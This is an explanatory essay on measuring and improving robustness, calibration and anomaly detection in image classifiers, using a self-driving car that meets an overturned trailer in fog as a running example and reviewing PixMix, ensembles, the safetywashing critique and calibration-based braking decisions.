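# Robustness, calibration and anomaly detection in safety-critical systems: benefits, risks and costs

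## Robustness, calibration and anomaly detection in a self-driving car

Machine-learning researchers measure robustness, calibration and anomaly detection in classifiers, which are programs that label inputs such as images, sounds or patient records. Robustness is how well a classifier keeps its accuracy when its inputs are noisy, differ from the training data, or have been altered to fool it. Calibration is how closely a classifier's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the predictions that a calibrated classifier makes at 80% probability are right. Anomaly detection, which many papers call out-of-distribution detection, means scoring how much an input differs from the training data and flagging it when the score passes a threshold.

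Researchers often justify work on these properties by pointing to self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, where a wrong label can lead to injury. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) warns that classifiers tend to give wrong answers with high confidence, which could cause serious accidents. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) argues that if a self-driving car's obstacle-detection network cannot confidently predict whether something is in the way, the car should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake.

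That argument goes from a component to a whole vehicle, which is a large step. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the dependability of a single unit, such as a classifier, from safety, which is a property of the whole system. Whether a better classifier prevents a crash also depends on several other pieces of software, the brakes and, in many cars, a person.

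### Driver assistance and automated driving

"Self-driving" can mean either driver assistance or automated driving. In driver assistance, the car can steer and brake by itself, but a person must supervise at all times. In automated driving, the system drives without supervision, but only within its operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and hours in which it has approval to operate. A robotaxi's domain might include one city's streets by day and night but exclude dense fog. To argue that such a car is ready, a developer can write a safety case. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) describes this as a formal explanation, with evidence, of how a company decided that a system is safe enough for public roads without a human driver.

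Both driver assistance and automated driving need a fallback for when the system can no longer drive normally. The car can slow, stop, pull over or hand control to a person. Under driver assistance the fallback is mostly the driver, who may have very little time to respond. An automated car has to manage by itself, at least for the first few seconds, so it also has to recognise when conditions have left its operational design domain. This is difficult when conditions change gradually, such as when fog thickens over a kilometre.

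### One camera frame

Suppose a self-driving car is on a motorway in fog. A lorry has overturned ahead, and its trailer lies across two lanes with the underside facing the traffic.

The car's camera records the trailer as a pale grey shape on a slightly paler background. Lidar (which uses laser pulses) and radar measure distances in the same scene. The camera frame differs from most of the classifier's training data, a difference researchers call distribution shift. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) lists changes in weather and camera set-up among the causes of distribution shift in driving.

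Next the classifier labels the objects in the frame and attaches a probability to each label. A classifier that is robust to fog is more likely to label the trailer as a vehicle, while a fragile one might label it "road sign" or return nothing. Tracking software then links the detections from one frame to the next and estimates each object's position and speed. If the label flickers between frames, the tracker may discard the object as noise.

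Prediction software estimates where every tracked object will be over the next few seconds. An overturned trailer will stay where it is, but a predictor that receives the label "lorry" could reasonably predict that it will drive on. The planner uses these forecasts to choose a path and a speed, and it needs calibrated probabilities to do this well. If the classifier gives a 30% probability that the grey shape is solid, and that figure is accurate, the planner should brake, because a needless slowdown does far less harm than a collision. But if things the classifier rates at 30% are solid 80% of the time, the planner will underestimate the risk even though its own arithmetic is correct. The last step sends the planner's choice to the brakes.

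Anomaly detection works alongside this sequence as one form of runtime monitor, software that checks another component while it operates and warns when that component may be wrong. The underside of a trailer, with its axles pointing at the camera, may look like nothing in the training data, and a high anomaly score can indicate that the planner shouldn't rely on the label at all. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) describes using such a warning to call in a human or to continue under a more conservative fallback policy. Houben and colleagues give a carnival and a cycling race as examples of events that should trigger a warning. They also note that, when they wrote, researchers had tested such detectors mainly on whole images and had done little on locating an odd object within a street scene, which the car needs to do.

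Not all self-driving cars divide the work into these steps. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design built around one large model. According to *AI driver learns in simulated environments*, a forum post that quotes Waymo's text, one part of that model fuses camera, lidar and radar data for rapid reactions and another interprets rare and complicated scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour, generates trajectories and produces signals for validating them. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, describes the first two parts as fast and slow thinking. Other companies rely more on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, criticised that approach in Axios' *Waymo says there's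 no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), arguing that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car on the road cannot reload and try again. Waymo competes with those companies, so his view is not neutral. Still, an end-to-end network need not output any label or probability along the way, and if it doesn't, engineers have less to measure.

### Measuring robustness

A robustness score depends on how the tester alters the images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, frost and fog, to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each corruption had five levels of severity. For the fog corruption, an algorithm generates different fog for each image.

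Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an early deep network that serves as a yardstick:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 values, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scored 76.7% overall and 66% on fog. On clean images, its error rate was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, or 55% of AlexNet's, so its relative advantage was smaller in fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a version that subtracts each network's clean error first, and by that measure they found next to no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer networks' lower corruption errors mostly reflected fewer mistakes on all images, including clean ones.

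Adversarial robustness is something else. Corruption robustness is an average over disturbances that nobody aimed at the classifier. Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst small change that an attacker could find, often written

$$\min_{\|\delta\|<b}\;P\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the image, $y$ the right label, and $\delta$ a change no larger than a budget $b$. Fog on a motorway belongs with the averages. Papers often write "robustness" for either.

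### Measuring calibration

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y\mid\hat{P}=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p$$

so that among predictions made with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct. Nobody can check this for every possible $p$ with finite data. The usual way round is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare, within each bin $B_m$, the average confidence with the share that was right. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighted by how many of the $n$ predictions fall in each bin:

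$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root at the end, which gives large gaps more weight:

$$\mathrm{RMS}=\sqrt{\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big)^2}$$

Suppose the car's classifier labels ten objects. It gives five labels a confidence of 90%, and three of those are right. It gives the other five 50%, and two of those are right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, each with a weight of one half. The expected calibration error is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, or 20%. The RMS error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.01, about 22%. (Ten predictions are far too few for a real estimate, since one lucky answer moves a bin of five by 20 points. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used about 100 predictions per bin.)

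An engineer could correct these probabilities in more than one way. If the classifier assigned 60% where it now assigns 90%, and 40% where it now assigns 50%, both errors would fall to zero. They would also fall to zero if it assigned 50% to all ten labels, because half of the ten are right. The probabilities would then be perfectly calibrated, but the planner couldn't use them to distinguish the labels that are more likely to be right.

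### Measuring anomaly detection

The simplest anomaly score, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, is the highest probability the classifier gives to any label. A low value suggests that the input is anomalous.

Accuracy is a poor way to judge the result. If one frame in ten thousand is anomalous, a detector that never raises a flag is right 99.99% of the time. Researchers therefore report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one:

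$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{anomalous}})>s(x_{\text{normal}})\big)$$

A detector that guesses gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. The AUROC covers all thresholds at once, but a car has to run with one of them. The false alarm rate at 95% detection fixes it. Set the threshold $t$ so that the detector catches 95% of anomalies, then count the share of normal inputs that it flags as well:

$$\mathrm{FPR95}=P\big(s(x_{\text{normal}})\ge t\big),\qquad P\big(s(x_{\text{anomalous}})\ge t\big)=0.95$$

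AUROC and the false alarm rate can give very different impressions of the same detector. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich tested the baseline on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and got an AUROC of 89.3%, which sounds respectable. But the false alarm rate was 34.9%, so the detector would flag about 350 of every 1,000 ordinary images.

Some papers reverse the definition of FPR95, so readers should check it before comparing results. *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) defines it as the share of anomalies that the detector accepts as normal when it correctly accepts 95% of normal inputs.

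### Why one property does not bring the others

Robustness concerns which label a classifier ranks highest. Calibration concerns whether its probabilities are right on average, and anomaly detection requires only that strange inputs get higher anomaly scores than familiar ones. A classifier can do well on any one of these and badly on the other two.

The ten predictions above show that ranking and calibration can change independently. When the labels' confidence is used to tell right answers from wrong ones, its AUROC is 60%. Changing the reported confidences to 60% and 40% removes the calibration error without changing the AUROC. Changing them all to 50% also removes the calibration error, but lowers the AUROC to 50%.

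Hendrycks and Gimpel found the reverse case in practice. They fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its answers an average probability of 91%, although none of them could have been right. These probabilities were very badly calibrated, but real digits tended to get even higher ones, so the classifier's probabilities could still be used to separate noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%.

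Training can also improve a network's accuracy while making its calibration worse. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its probabilities on test images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Their explanation is that once a network gets nearly every training example right, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a single fitted number. This does not affect accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out, so it cannot help the car recognise a trailer in fog.

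The broadest comparison is *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), which measured 326 image models on nine qualities. Many of the qualities improved together, but calibration error had a statistically significant correlation with only three of the other eight. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, kept far more of their accuracy than ordinary models did on sketches, silhouettes and other changes of style (a relative score of 1.00 against 0.56), yet their calibration error was more than seven times as large. *Beyond Accuracy* leaves out anomaly detection because the result depends on which detection method is used with the model.

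It may still be possible to improve every safety measure at once. *PixMix* (2021) reports that its training method beats the ordinary baseline on all five safety measures tested.

### Broader impact statements and their claims

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every submission to include a broader impact statement on the work's possible consequences for society. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), the statement had to cover both positive and negative outcomes and did not count towards the page limit. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) records that the organisers wanted researchers to consider "nefarious uses and the consequences of failure", but reviewers could not reject a paper for its statement alone.

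Broader impact statements are an uneven source. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) gathers 1,898 of them, but *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* summarises a survey of 50 researchers in which many called the requirement a burden and most had spent less than two hours on the text. The statements are therefore better read as hypotheses than as findings.

For robustness, calibration and anomaly detection, the hypotheses come down to four:

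- Fewer accidents: the system makes fewer errors, or notices them in time to do something safe.
- Over-reliance: drivers and clinicians pay less attention to a system that seldom fails, and then miss the failure that does come.
- Misuse: a classifier that withstands bad inputs also works better for surveillance or weapons.
- Computing cost: the methods use extra computation, in training, on board, or both.

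Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, supply a typical statement. Adversarial training teaches a classifier on images that contain worst-case small changes. It costs some accuracy on clean images, and a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attacked}}$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss that training tries to reduce. Developers normally fix $\lambda$ before training and must retrain to change it. Wang and colleagues made it an input, so that a user can turn it like a dial afterwards. On photographs of house numbers, one model ranged from 97.07% accuracy on clean images and 37.32% on attacked ones to 94.43% and 62.16%.

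In their broader impact section, they say the idea came from problems in their own self-driving work, and suggest that a vehicle could prioritize robustness in adverse conditions. They name biometrics and medical imaging as other uses, and list less retraining as a benefit. They imply that there would be fewer accidents, but don't quite claim it. They mention no risks, such as over-reliance or misuse, even though biometrics includes face recognition.

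The proposal has two problems in the case of the foggy trailer. First, someone or something must notice the adverse conditions and turn the dial. An anomaly detector or a well-calibrated confidence score could detect them, but the method includes neither. Second, the dial increases resistance to attacks, which may not help in fog. In the comparison by Hesse and colleagues, adversarially trained models kept 62% of their clean accuracy on corrupted images, while ordinary models kept 66%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result gives no reason to expect the method to help in fog. Wang and colleagues tested the method on house numbers and everyday objects, not on a vehicle.

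## Training methods that make classifiers more reliable

To make a classifier more reliable, a developer can change the images it trains on, change the loss that training reduces, or combine several networks. Changing the images is often easiest because the network stays the same. In this method, called data augmentation, developers add altered copies of the training images, such as cropped or mirrored ones, and keep the original labels. Ordinary training already includes some cropping and mirroring, but PixMix alters images much more heavily.

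### How PixMix works

PixMix blends training photographs with abstract pictures. *PixMix* describes a collection of 14,230 fractals, which are patterns with similar detail at many scales, and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular units in a neural network. For each training photograph, the software takes these steps:

1. Half of the time, alter the photograph in a standard way, for example by rotating it.
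2. Pick a random number of mixing rounds, from zero to four.
3. In each round, pick either a freshly altered copy of the photograph or a picture from the collection.
4. Blend the pick into the current image, by addition or by multiplication.
5. Train on the result as usual, with the photograph's original label.

If $x$ is the current image and $z$ the picture to blend in, the two kinds of mixing are roughly

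$$x\leftarrow a\,x+b\,z\qquad\text{or}\qquad x\leftarrow x^{a}\,z^{b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are random weights that need not add up to one. After two rounds, a photograph of a lorry might have a pale spiral across its side, but the right answer is still "lorry". Training therefore favours features that survive the mixing.

The PixMix paper attributes the method's benefits to structural complexity, meaning how much organisation an image contains. Random noise is very hard to describe pixel by pixel, but it has almost no organisation. Rotating a photograph changes it without making it more complex. Fractals have structure at every scale, and the paper argues that earlier augmentation methods added very little structural complexity.

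### What PixMix improved

The main experiment used CIFAR-100 and a 40-layer network. The table compares PixMix with ordinary training (random cropping and mirroring) and with five other methods, explained below. The calibration errors are for corrupted images.

| Training method | Error on corrupted images | Error on attacked images | RMS calibration error | Anomaly AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0% | 96.5% | 31.2% | 77.7% |
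| Cutout | 51.5% | 98.5% | 31.1% | 74.3% |
| Mixup | 48.0% | 97.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| CutMix | 51.5% | 97.0% | 29.3% | 74.4% |
| AugMix | 35.4% | 95.6% | 18.8% | 84.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 51.5% | 97.2% | 15.2% | 90.3% |
| PixMix | 30.5% | 92.9% | 8.1% | 89.3% |

(The paper's other tables give 96.8% for ordinary training on attacked images, and its appendix has slightly different figures for outlier exposure. Neither affects the comparisons here.)

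PixMix also reduced how often the classifier's label flipped in sequences of gradually changing images, from 10.7% of the time to 5.7%. Steadier labels could help a car's tracking software.

PixMix's adversarial result is much weaker than its others, and the method doesn't give useful protection against an attacker. It had the lowest adversarial error of the methods compared, but attacks still succeeded on about 93% of images, even though they could change each pixel by at most 2 on a 0–255 scale. On ImageNet, the same attacks reduced every tested method's accuracy to zero.

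PixMix's developers describe it as the first method to improve all five measures. Their main table supports this, but compares PixMix only with Cutout, Mixup and CutMix. Their fuller tables weaken the claim, because AugMix also improved all five measures on CIFAR-100, and both AugMix and AutoAugment beat ordinary training on every reported measure on ImageNet. AugMix fell short only in anomaly detection on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC was 89.2% against 91.9% for ordinary training. PixMix's gains were usually larger, but the developers tested AugMix without a component that needs at least three times the memory, so the full version might have done better.

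On foggy ImageNet images, an ordinary ResNet-50 made 69% as many errors as AlexNet, and one trained with PixMix made 58% as many. On clean images, the figures were 55% and 52%, so PixMix recovered much of the advantage over AlexNet that the ordinary network lost in fog. PixMix helped more with random pixel noise (78% to 53%) and much less with motion blur (81% to 77%), which a camera on a moving car will often produce.

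### Where PixMix's gains come from

The developers also ran PixMix without any fractals or feature visualizations, blending each photograph only with altered copies of itself. They conclude that this severely harms every safety measure. The results were worse than the full method's, but error on corrupted images was 34.1%, about four-fifths of the way from ordinary training's 50.0% to full PixMix's 30.5%. Calibration error was 15.5%, about two-thirds of the way, and the anomaly AUROC was 86.5%, about three-quarters. Most of the benefit on these measures seems to come from the blending, and structural complexity can explain only the rest.

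The abstract pictures reduced error more than ordinary photographs did. When the developers used 300,000 ordinary photographs from the web instead, error on corrupted images was 34.5%, no better than with no added pictures. Error was 33.9% with an older set of black-and-white fractals and 32.3% with the new fractals alone. The new fractals' complexity might explain why they work better, but so might their colour or variety, since they are in colour and people had selected them for their looks.

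The anomaly detection gains also depend on the kind of anomaly. In a separate test by its developers, on a classifier of scenes such as kitchens and beaches, PixMix raised the average AUROC across seven kinds of anomaly from 64.2% to 87.6%. Three of the seven were synthetic (two types of random noise and computer-generated blobs), and PixMix scored 100% on all three. On photographs of scene types missing from the training data, which a car is far more likely to meet than a frame of random noise, it scored 62.3%, against 61.5% for the ordinary classifier.

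### How the other methods work

Mixup blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_1+(1-\lambda)y_2$$

Mixup labels an image that is 60% lorry and 40% bus as 60% "lorry" and 40% "bus". This teaches the network to give less extreme probabilities, which probably explains why Mixup cut calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 31.2% to 13.0%. It may also explain why anomaly detection got worse, because anomalies stand out less if ordinary images get moderate probabilities too. Mixup did not always improve calibration. On ImageNet, it reduced calibration error on corrupted images from 12.0% to 7.3%, but raised it from 19.7% to 44.6% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same objects.

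Cutout blanks out a patch of each training image. CutMix fills the patch with part of another image and splits the label between the two images in proportion to their area. On CIFAR-100, both methods slightly increased the error on corrupted images and made anomaly detection worse, but CutMix can help when something hides part of an object. *MergeMix* (2025) reports tests of a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, on partly hidden ImageNet images. With half of each image hidden, CutMix raised accuracy from 67.9% to 72.9%. This is not surprising, because CutMix's training images already have missing pieces. Mixup also helped at that level, but with 90% hidden it did slightly worse than ordinary training. These tests are more relevant than tests with fog or noise to recognising a lorry half-hidden behind a van.

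AugMix passes copies of an image through several chains of simple alterations and blends the results. Its full version adds a loss that penalises the network for giving different answers to different versions of one image. On ImageNet, AugMix matched PixMix on fog and beat it on motion blur, where AugMix made 74% as many errors as AlexNet and PixMix made 77% as many.

Outlier exposure adds a second set of images that belong to none of the classes. The network learns to label the normal images correctly and to spread its probability evenly over all $K$ labels for the outliers:

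$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{-\log p_y(x)}_{\text{normal image}}+\;\lambda\,\underbrace{\Big(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big)}_{\text{outlier}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to label $k$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, outlier exposure had the best anomaly AUROC and roughly halved calibration error, but it did not improve robustness. It also needs a large and varied collection of outliers. PixMix came within one percentage point of its AUROC without such a collection. This surprised the developers, who had expected anomalies to become harder to detect because PixMix trains the network to give strange-looking images ordinary labels.

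The adversarial training that Wang and colleagues made adjustable has this basic form:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le b}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner step simulates the attacker, and the outer step adjusts the network's weights $\theta$. The trade-offs can be severe. In the ImageNet tests in *PixMix*, one adversarially trained network had a clean error of 45.5%, compared with 23.9% for the ordinary network, and an anomaly AUROC of 69.8%, compared with 79.7%. Its error on corrupted images was also higher. Its labels flipped much less often as images gradually changed, which helps a tracker only when the labels are correct.

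A deep ensemble trains several networks separately and combines their outputs. If the networks make different mistakes, some cancel out. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) combined up to five networks that identify animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The ensembles did better on nearly every measure except anomaly detection, and going from four networks to five made little difference. Disagreement between the networks can itself serve as an anomaly score, but Corso and colleagues didn't test that.

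In a car, an ensemble of five networks must process every camera frame five times. Single-pass uncertainty methods are meant to give a similar warning from one run of one network. Some add an extra output that estimates whether the label is right. Others measure how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. Neither *PixMix* nor Corso and colleagues trained networks of this kind, so their results don't show whether one pass can replace an ensemble.

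### Whether the three properties improve together

Corso and colleagues tested 521 models on three tasks: identifying 182 kinds of animal in images from wildlife cameras, classifying land use in satellite images, and detecting breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. Each task includes a realistic distribution shift. The cancer detectors, for example, were trained on slides from three hospitals and tested on slides from others.

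To separate robustness from accuracy, they divided a model's accuracy on shifted data by its accuracy on familiar data:

$$s_{\text{robust}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{accuracy on shift } i}{\text{accuracy on familiar data}}$$

A model whose performance does not drop under the shifts scores 1 for robustness to them. The overall reliability score is the average of this score and the scores for accuracy, adversarial robustness, calibration and anomaly detection.

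They then asked whether a model that does well on one property tends to do well on another. Since some training methods improve several properties, they first subtracted the average scores for each group of methods. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in one score that is explained by a straight-line relationship with the other. Here "robustness" means robustness to distribution shift.

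| Pair of properties | Wildlife | Satellite | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and calibration | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Robustness and anomaly detection | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Calibration and anomaly detection | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

More robust models also tended to be somewhat better calibrated on all three tasks, mostly because models that started from large pretrained networks improved on both measures. Anomaly detection was only weakly related to either, except on the satellite task. Knowing that a model is accurate in fog therefore gives a developer almost no information about whether it can flag an overturned trailer.

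Changing the training method can improve several properties at once. The best models trained with data augmentation beat the best ordinary models by about 0.08 on the reliability score, which runs from 0 to 1. The best ensembles gained about 0.12, and fine-tuned pretrained networks about 0.08. These figures may somewhat overstate the gains, because comparing the best model in each group favours groups with more models or more varied settings, and each ensemble was the best of 50 random combinations.

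The average also gives resistance to attacks the same weight as calibration, although a hospital may care much more about calibration. Corso and colleagues say that the weights should depend on the application. They also set no pass mark, because acceptable failure rates differ so much. Some aviation standards allow one failure in a billion hours, while far higher rates are sometimes acceptable in medicine when the alternative is also risky.

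### Large pretrained models

The networks in the 2021 CIFAR-100 comparison were small and trained from scratch. Developers can now start from a network already trained on a very large collection of images and fine-tune it on their own data. On the wildlife task, Corso and colleagues compared networks pretrained on ordinary labels, on the hashtags of billions of Instagram images, on images paired with text, and on filling in hidden parts of images. All four kinds of pretraining substantially improved calibration, anomaly detection and robustness to distribution shift. Larger versions of the same network did slightly better than smaller ones.

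Fine-tuning a network for a new task can also remove some of the robustness it gained from pretraining. Corso and colleagues describe earlier work in which a fine-tuned network reached 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet but averaged 68.6% on five shifted versions. Averaging its weights with those of the original pretrained network raised these figures to 87.1% and 77.4%. The combined network needs no more computation to run than either of the originals.

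In more recent tests by Hesse and colleagues, vision-language models were more robust to changes of style than ordinary models, but much worse calibrated. A large pretrained model may therefore be more robust in fog but still give the planner unreliable probabilities.

These results don't show how much PixMix would improve a network already trained on billions of varied images. Such a network may gain less from PixMix's fractals than one trained only on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet experiment tests this only partly, because its network was pretrained on ImageNet alone.

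### From small photographs to driving data

A CIFAR image is 32 pixels square and shows one object. A driving system has to find many objects in a large frame, some of them far away, and follow them over time. The experiments in *PixMix* and those by Corso and colleagues tested image classification, not a driving system.

*PixMix* offers some indirect evidence by citing earlier work in which robustness to artificial corruptions was correlated with robustness to some real changes in data. Corso and colleagues found less encouraging results when they compared mild artificial corruptions with two real shifts on each task. Performance under one shift only weakly predicted performance under another. On the wildlife and satellite tasks, accuracy on familiar data was a better predictor. On the cancer task, even that relationship was unreliable, so a detector that worked well in one hospital could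 do poorly in another.

The results for particular corruptions also call for caution, because each method tends to help most with the kinds of damage its training images resemble, as CutMix does with hidden objects. One noise-based method in the ImageNet tests slightly beat PixMix's average corruption score, but its anomaly AUROC was 71.7%, eight points lower than with ordinary training. Real fog also differs from computer-generated fog over a photograph, because it hides distant objects more than near ones, scatters light from headlights and affects lidar as well as the camera.

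Developers could test PixMix for driving by training the same detector twice, once with PixMix and once without, and comparing missed objects and false alarms on recordings from real fog. Until they have results like that, the CIFAR and ImageNet gains are a reason to try PixMix in a car, but developers can't use them to estimate how much safer the car would be.

### Do safety scores just measure capability?

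If a developer replaces a classifier with a larger one and its safety scores rise, the developer could advertise this as safety research, even though the larger classifier may simply be better at everything. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title term to mean presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety. They measured how closely each safety score follows capability across many models to see which scores allow this.

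The study used ImageNet accuracy to measure the capability of image classifiers. It ranked models by accuracy and by each safety score, then calculated the correlation between the accuracy ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more accurate models tend to score worse on safety. The study counted correlations below 40% as low.

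| Property | Measure | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Accuracy on naturally difficult photographs | 97.9% |
| Robustness | Accuracy on adversarially attacked images | −41.8% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 98.5% |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | 15.2% |

So the answer for robustness and calibration depends on the measure. The two calibration results differ because the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, also rewards accuracy. For a classifier's top label, it splits into two parts:

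$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(q_c-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[q_c(1-q_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence and $q_c$ is the share of predictions at that confidence that are right. Suppose one classifier always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another always states 80% but is right 95% of the time. Its confidence is off by 15 points, but its Brier score is about 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07, which is much better (lower is better). Ren and colleagues therefore recommend the RMS error for comparing different models.

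The choice of models may have produced part of the negative correlation for attacked images. The models in that comparison had undergone adversarial training against attacks of different strengths, and training against stronger attacks usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

Raw corruption error also tends to fall as general accuracy rises, as Hendrycks and Dietterich found when they subtracted errors on clean images from errors on corrupted ones. Ren and colleagues complain that later work moved away from measures that make this kind of correction.

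*Safetywashing* left out anomaly detection on the grounds that it lacked well-established benchmarks. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, had already compared anomaly detection performance with ImageNet accuracy. More accurate ordinary models tended to detect anomalies better, but some methods improved detection without a substantial gain in accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika also helped write *PixMix* and *Safetywashing*, so these three sources aren't independent.

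One reply to the safetywashing argument is that a car that makes fewer errors may be safer whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. They are concerned with how safety researchers should use their time, since those researchers could work on something else if larger models will fix a problem anyway. They also point out that greater capability can increase the harm from misuse. For a regulator deciding whether to approve a car, how often it fails matters more than why it improved.

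Comparing training methods on the same network can also remove much of the problem. In such a comparison on CIFAR-100, PixMix cut error on corrupted images by 19.5 percentage points but error on clean images by only one, from 21.3% to 20.3%. Ren and colleagues themselves cite PixMix as an example of progress on safety that does not depend on greater capability. But they doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons, since using a larger model is an easy way to raise a popular score.

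A high correlation with accuracy may also make a measure look more redundant than it is. The calibration comparison ranged from AlexNet (2012) to much newer and larger networks. Over that range, almost any measure that rewards accuracy will correlate strongly with it. A car developer choosing between five modern networks of similar accuracy could still find large differences in robustness.

A low correlation does not make a measure useful, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. RMS calibration error is largely independent of accuracy, but a classifier can get a perfect score by giving every label the same probability, as in the earlier example of ten predictions. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss a different objection, that safety work creates false confidence and leads companies to deploy systems too early. They reply that many companies had no credible safety effort at the time, but agree that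 researchers should watch for a false sense of security.

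## How calibrated probabilities change decisions

Better probabilities make a car safer only if they lead it to act differently. Whether they do depends on how costly its mistakes are.

### When the car should brake

Suppose the planner can either brake or drive on, and a shape ahead is solid with probability $p$. Braking when the shape is not solid incurs a loss of $C_{\text{false}}$, which includes the delay and the risk of being hit from behind. Driving into a solid object incurs a loss of $C_{\text{miss}}$. For simplicity, braking for a solid object incurs no loss.

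The expected cost of braking is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and the expected cost of driving on is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Braking is cheaper when

$$p\,C_{\text{miss}}>(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If missing a hazard is 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability of a hazard is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. It should therefore brake for a shape that has a 98% chance of being harmless, because the remaining 2% is above that threshold.

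Now suppose the network gives a faint grey shape a 0.5% probability of being solid, but 3% of the shapes it rates at 0.5% are solid. The planner drives on because 0.5% is below its 1% threshold for braking. If a needless stop counts as a loss of 1 and hitting a solid object as a loss of 99, driving on has an expected loss of 0.03 × 99 = 2.97, while braking has an expected loss of 0.97 × 1 = 0.97. The miscalibrated probability therefore increases the expected loss by 2.00 each time this happens.

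Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derive a general formula for this loss. If $q$ is the true frequency and $t$ the threshold, the loss is

$$(C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}})\,|q-t|$$

when the reported probability and the true frequency lie on opposite sides of the threshold, and zero otherwise. Here that gives 100 × |0.03 − 0.01| = 2.00.

So a small calibration error can do more harm than a large one. If the network outputs 20% where the truth is 60%, it is off by 40 percentage points, but the car brakes either way. The more harmful error in the example above was only 2.5 points. The expected calibration error ignores the threshold, so it would wrongly rank the 40-point error as worse.

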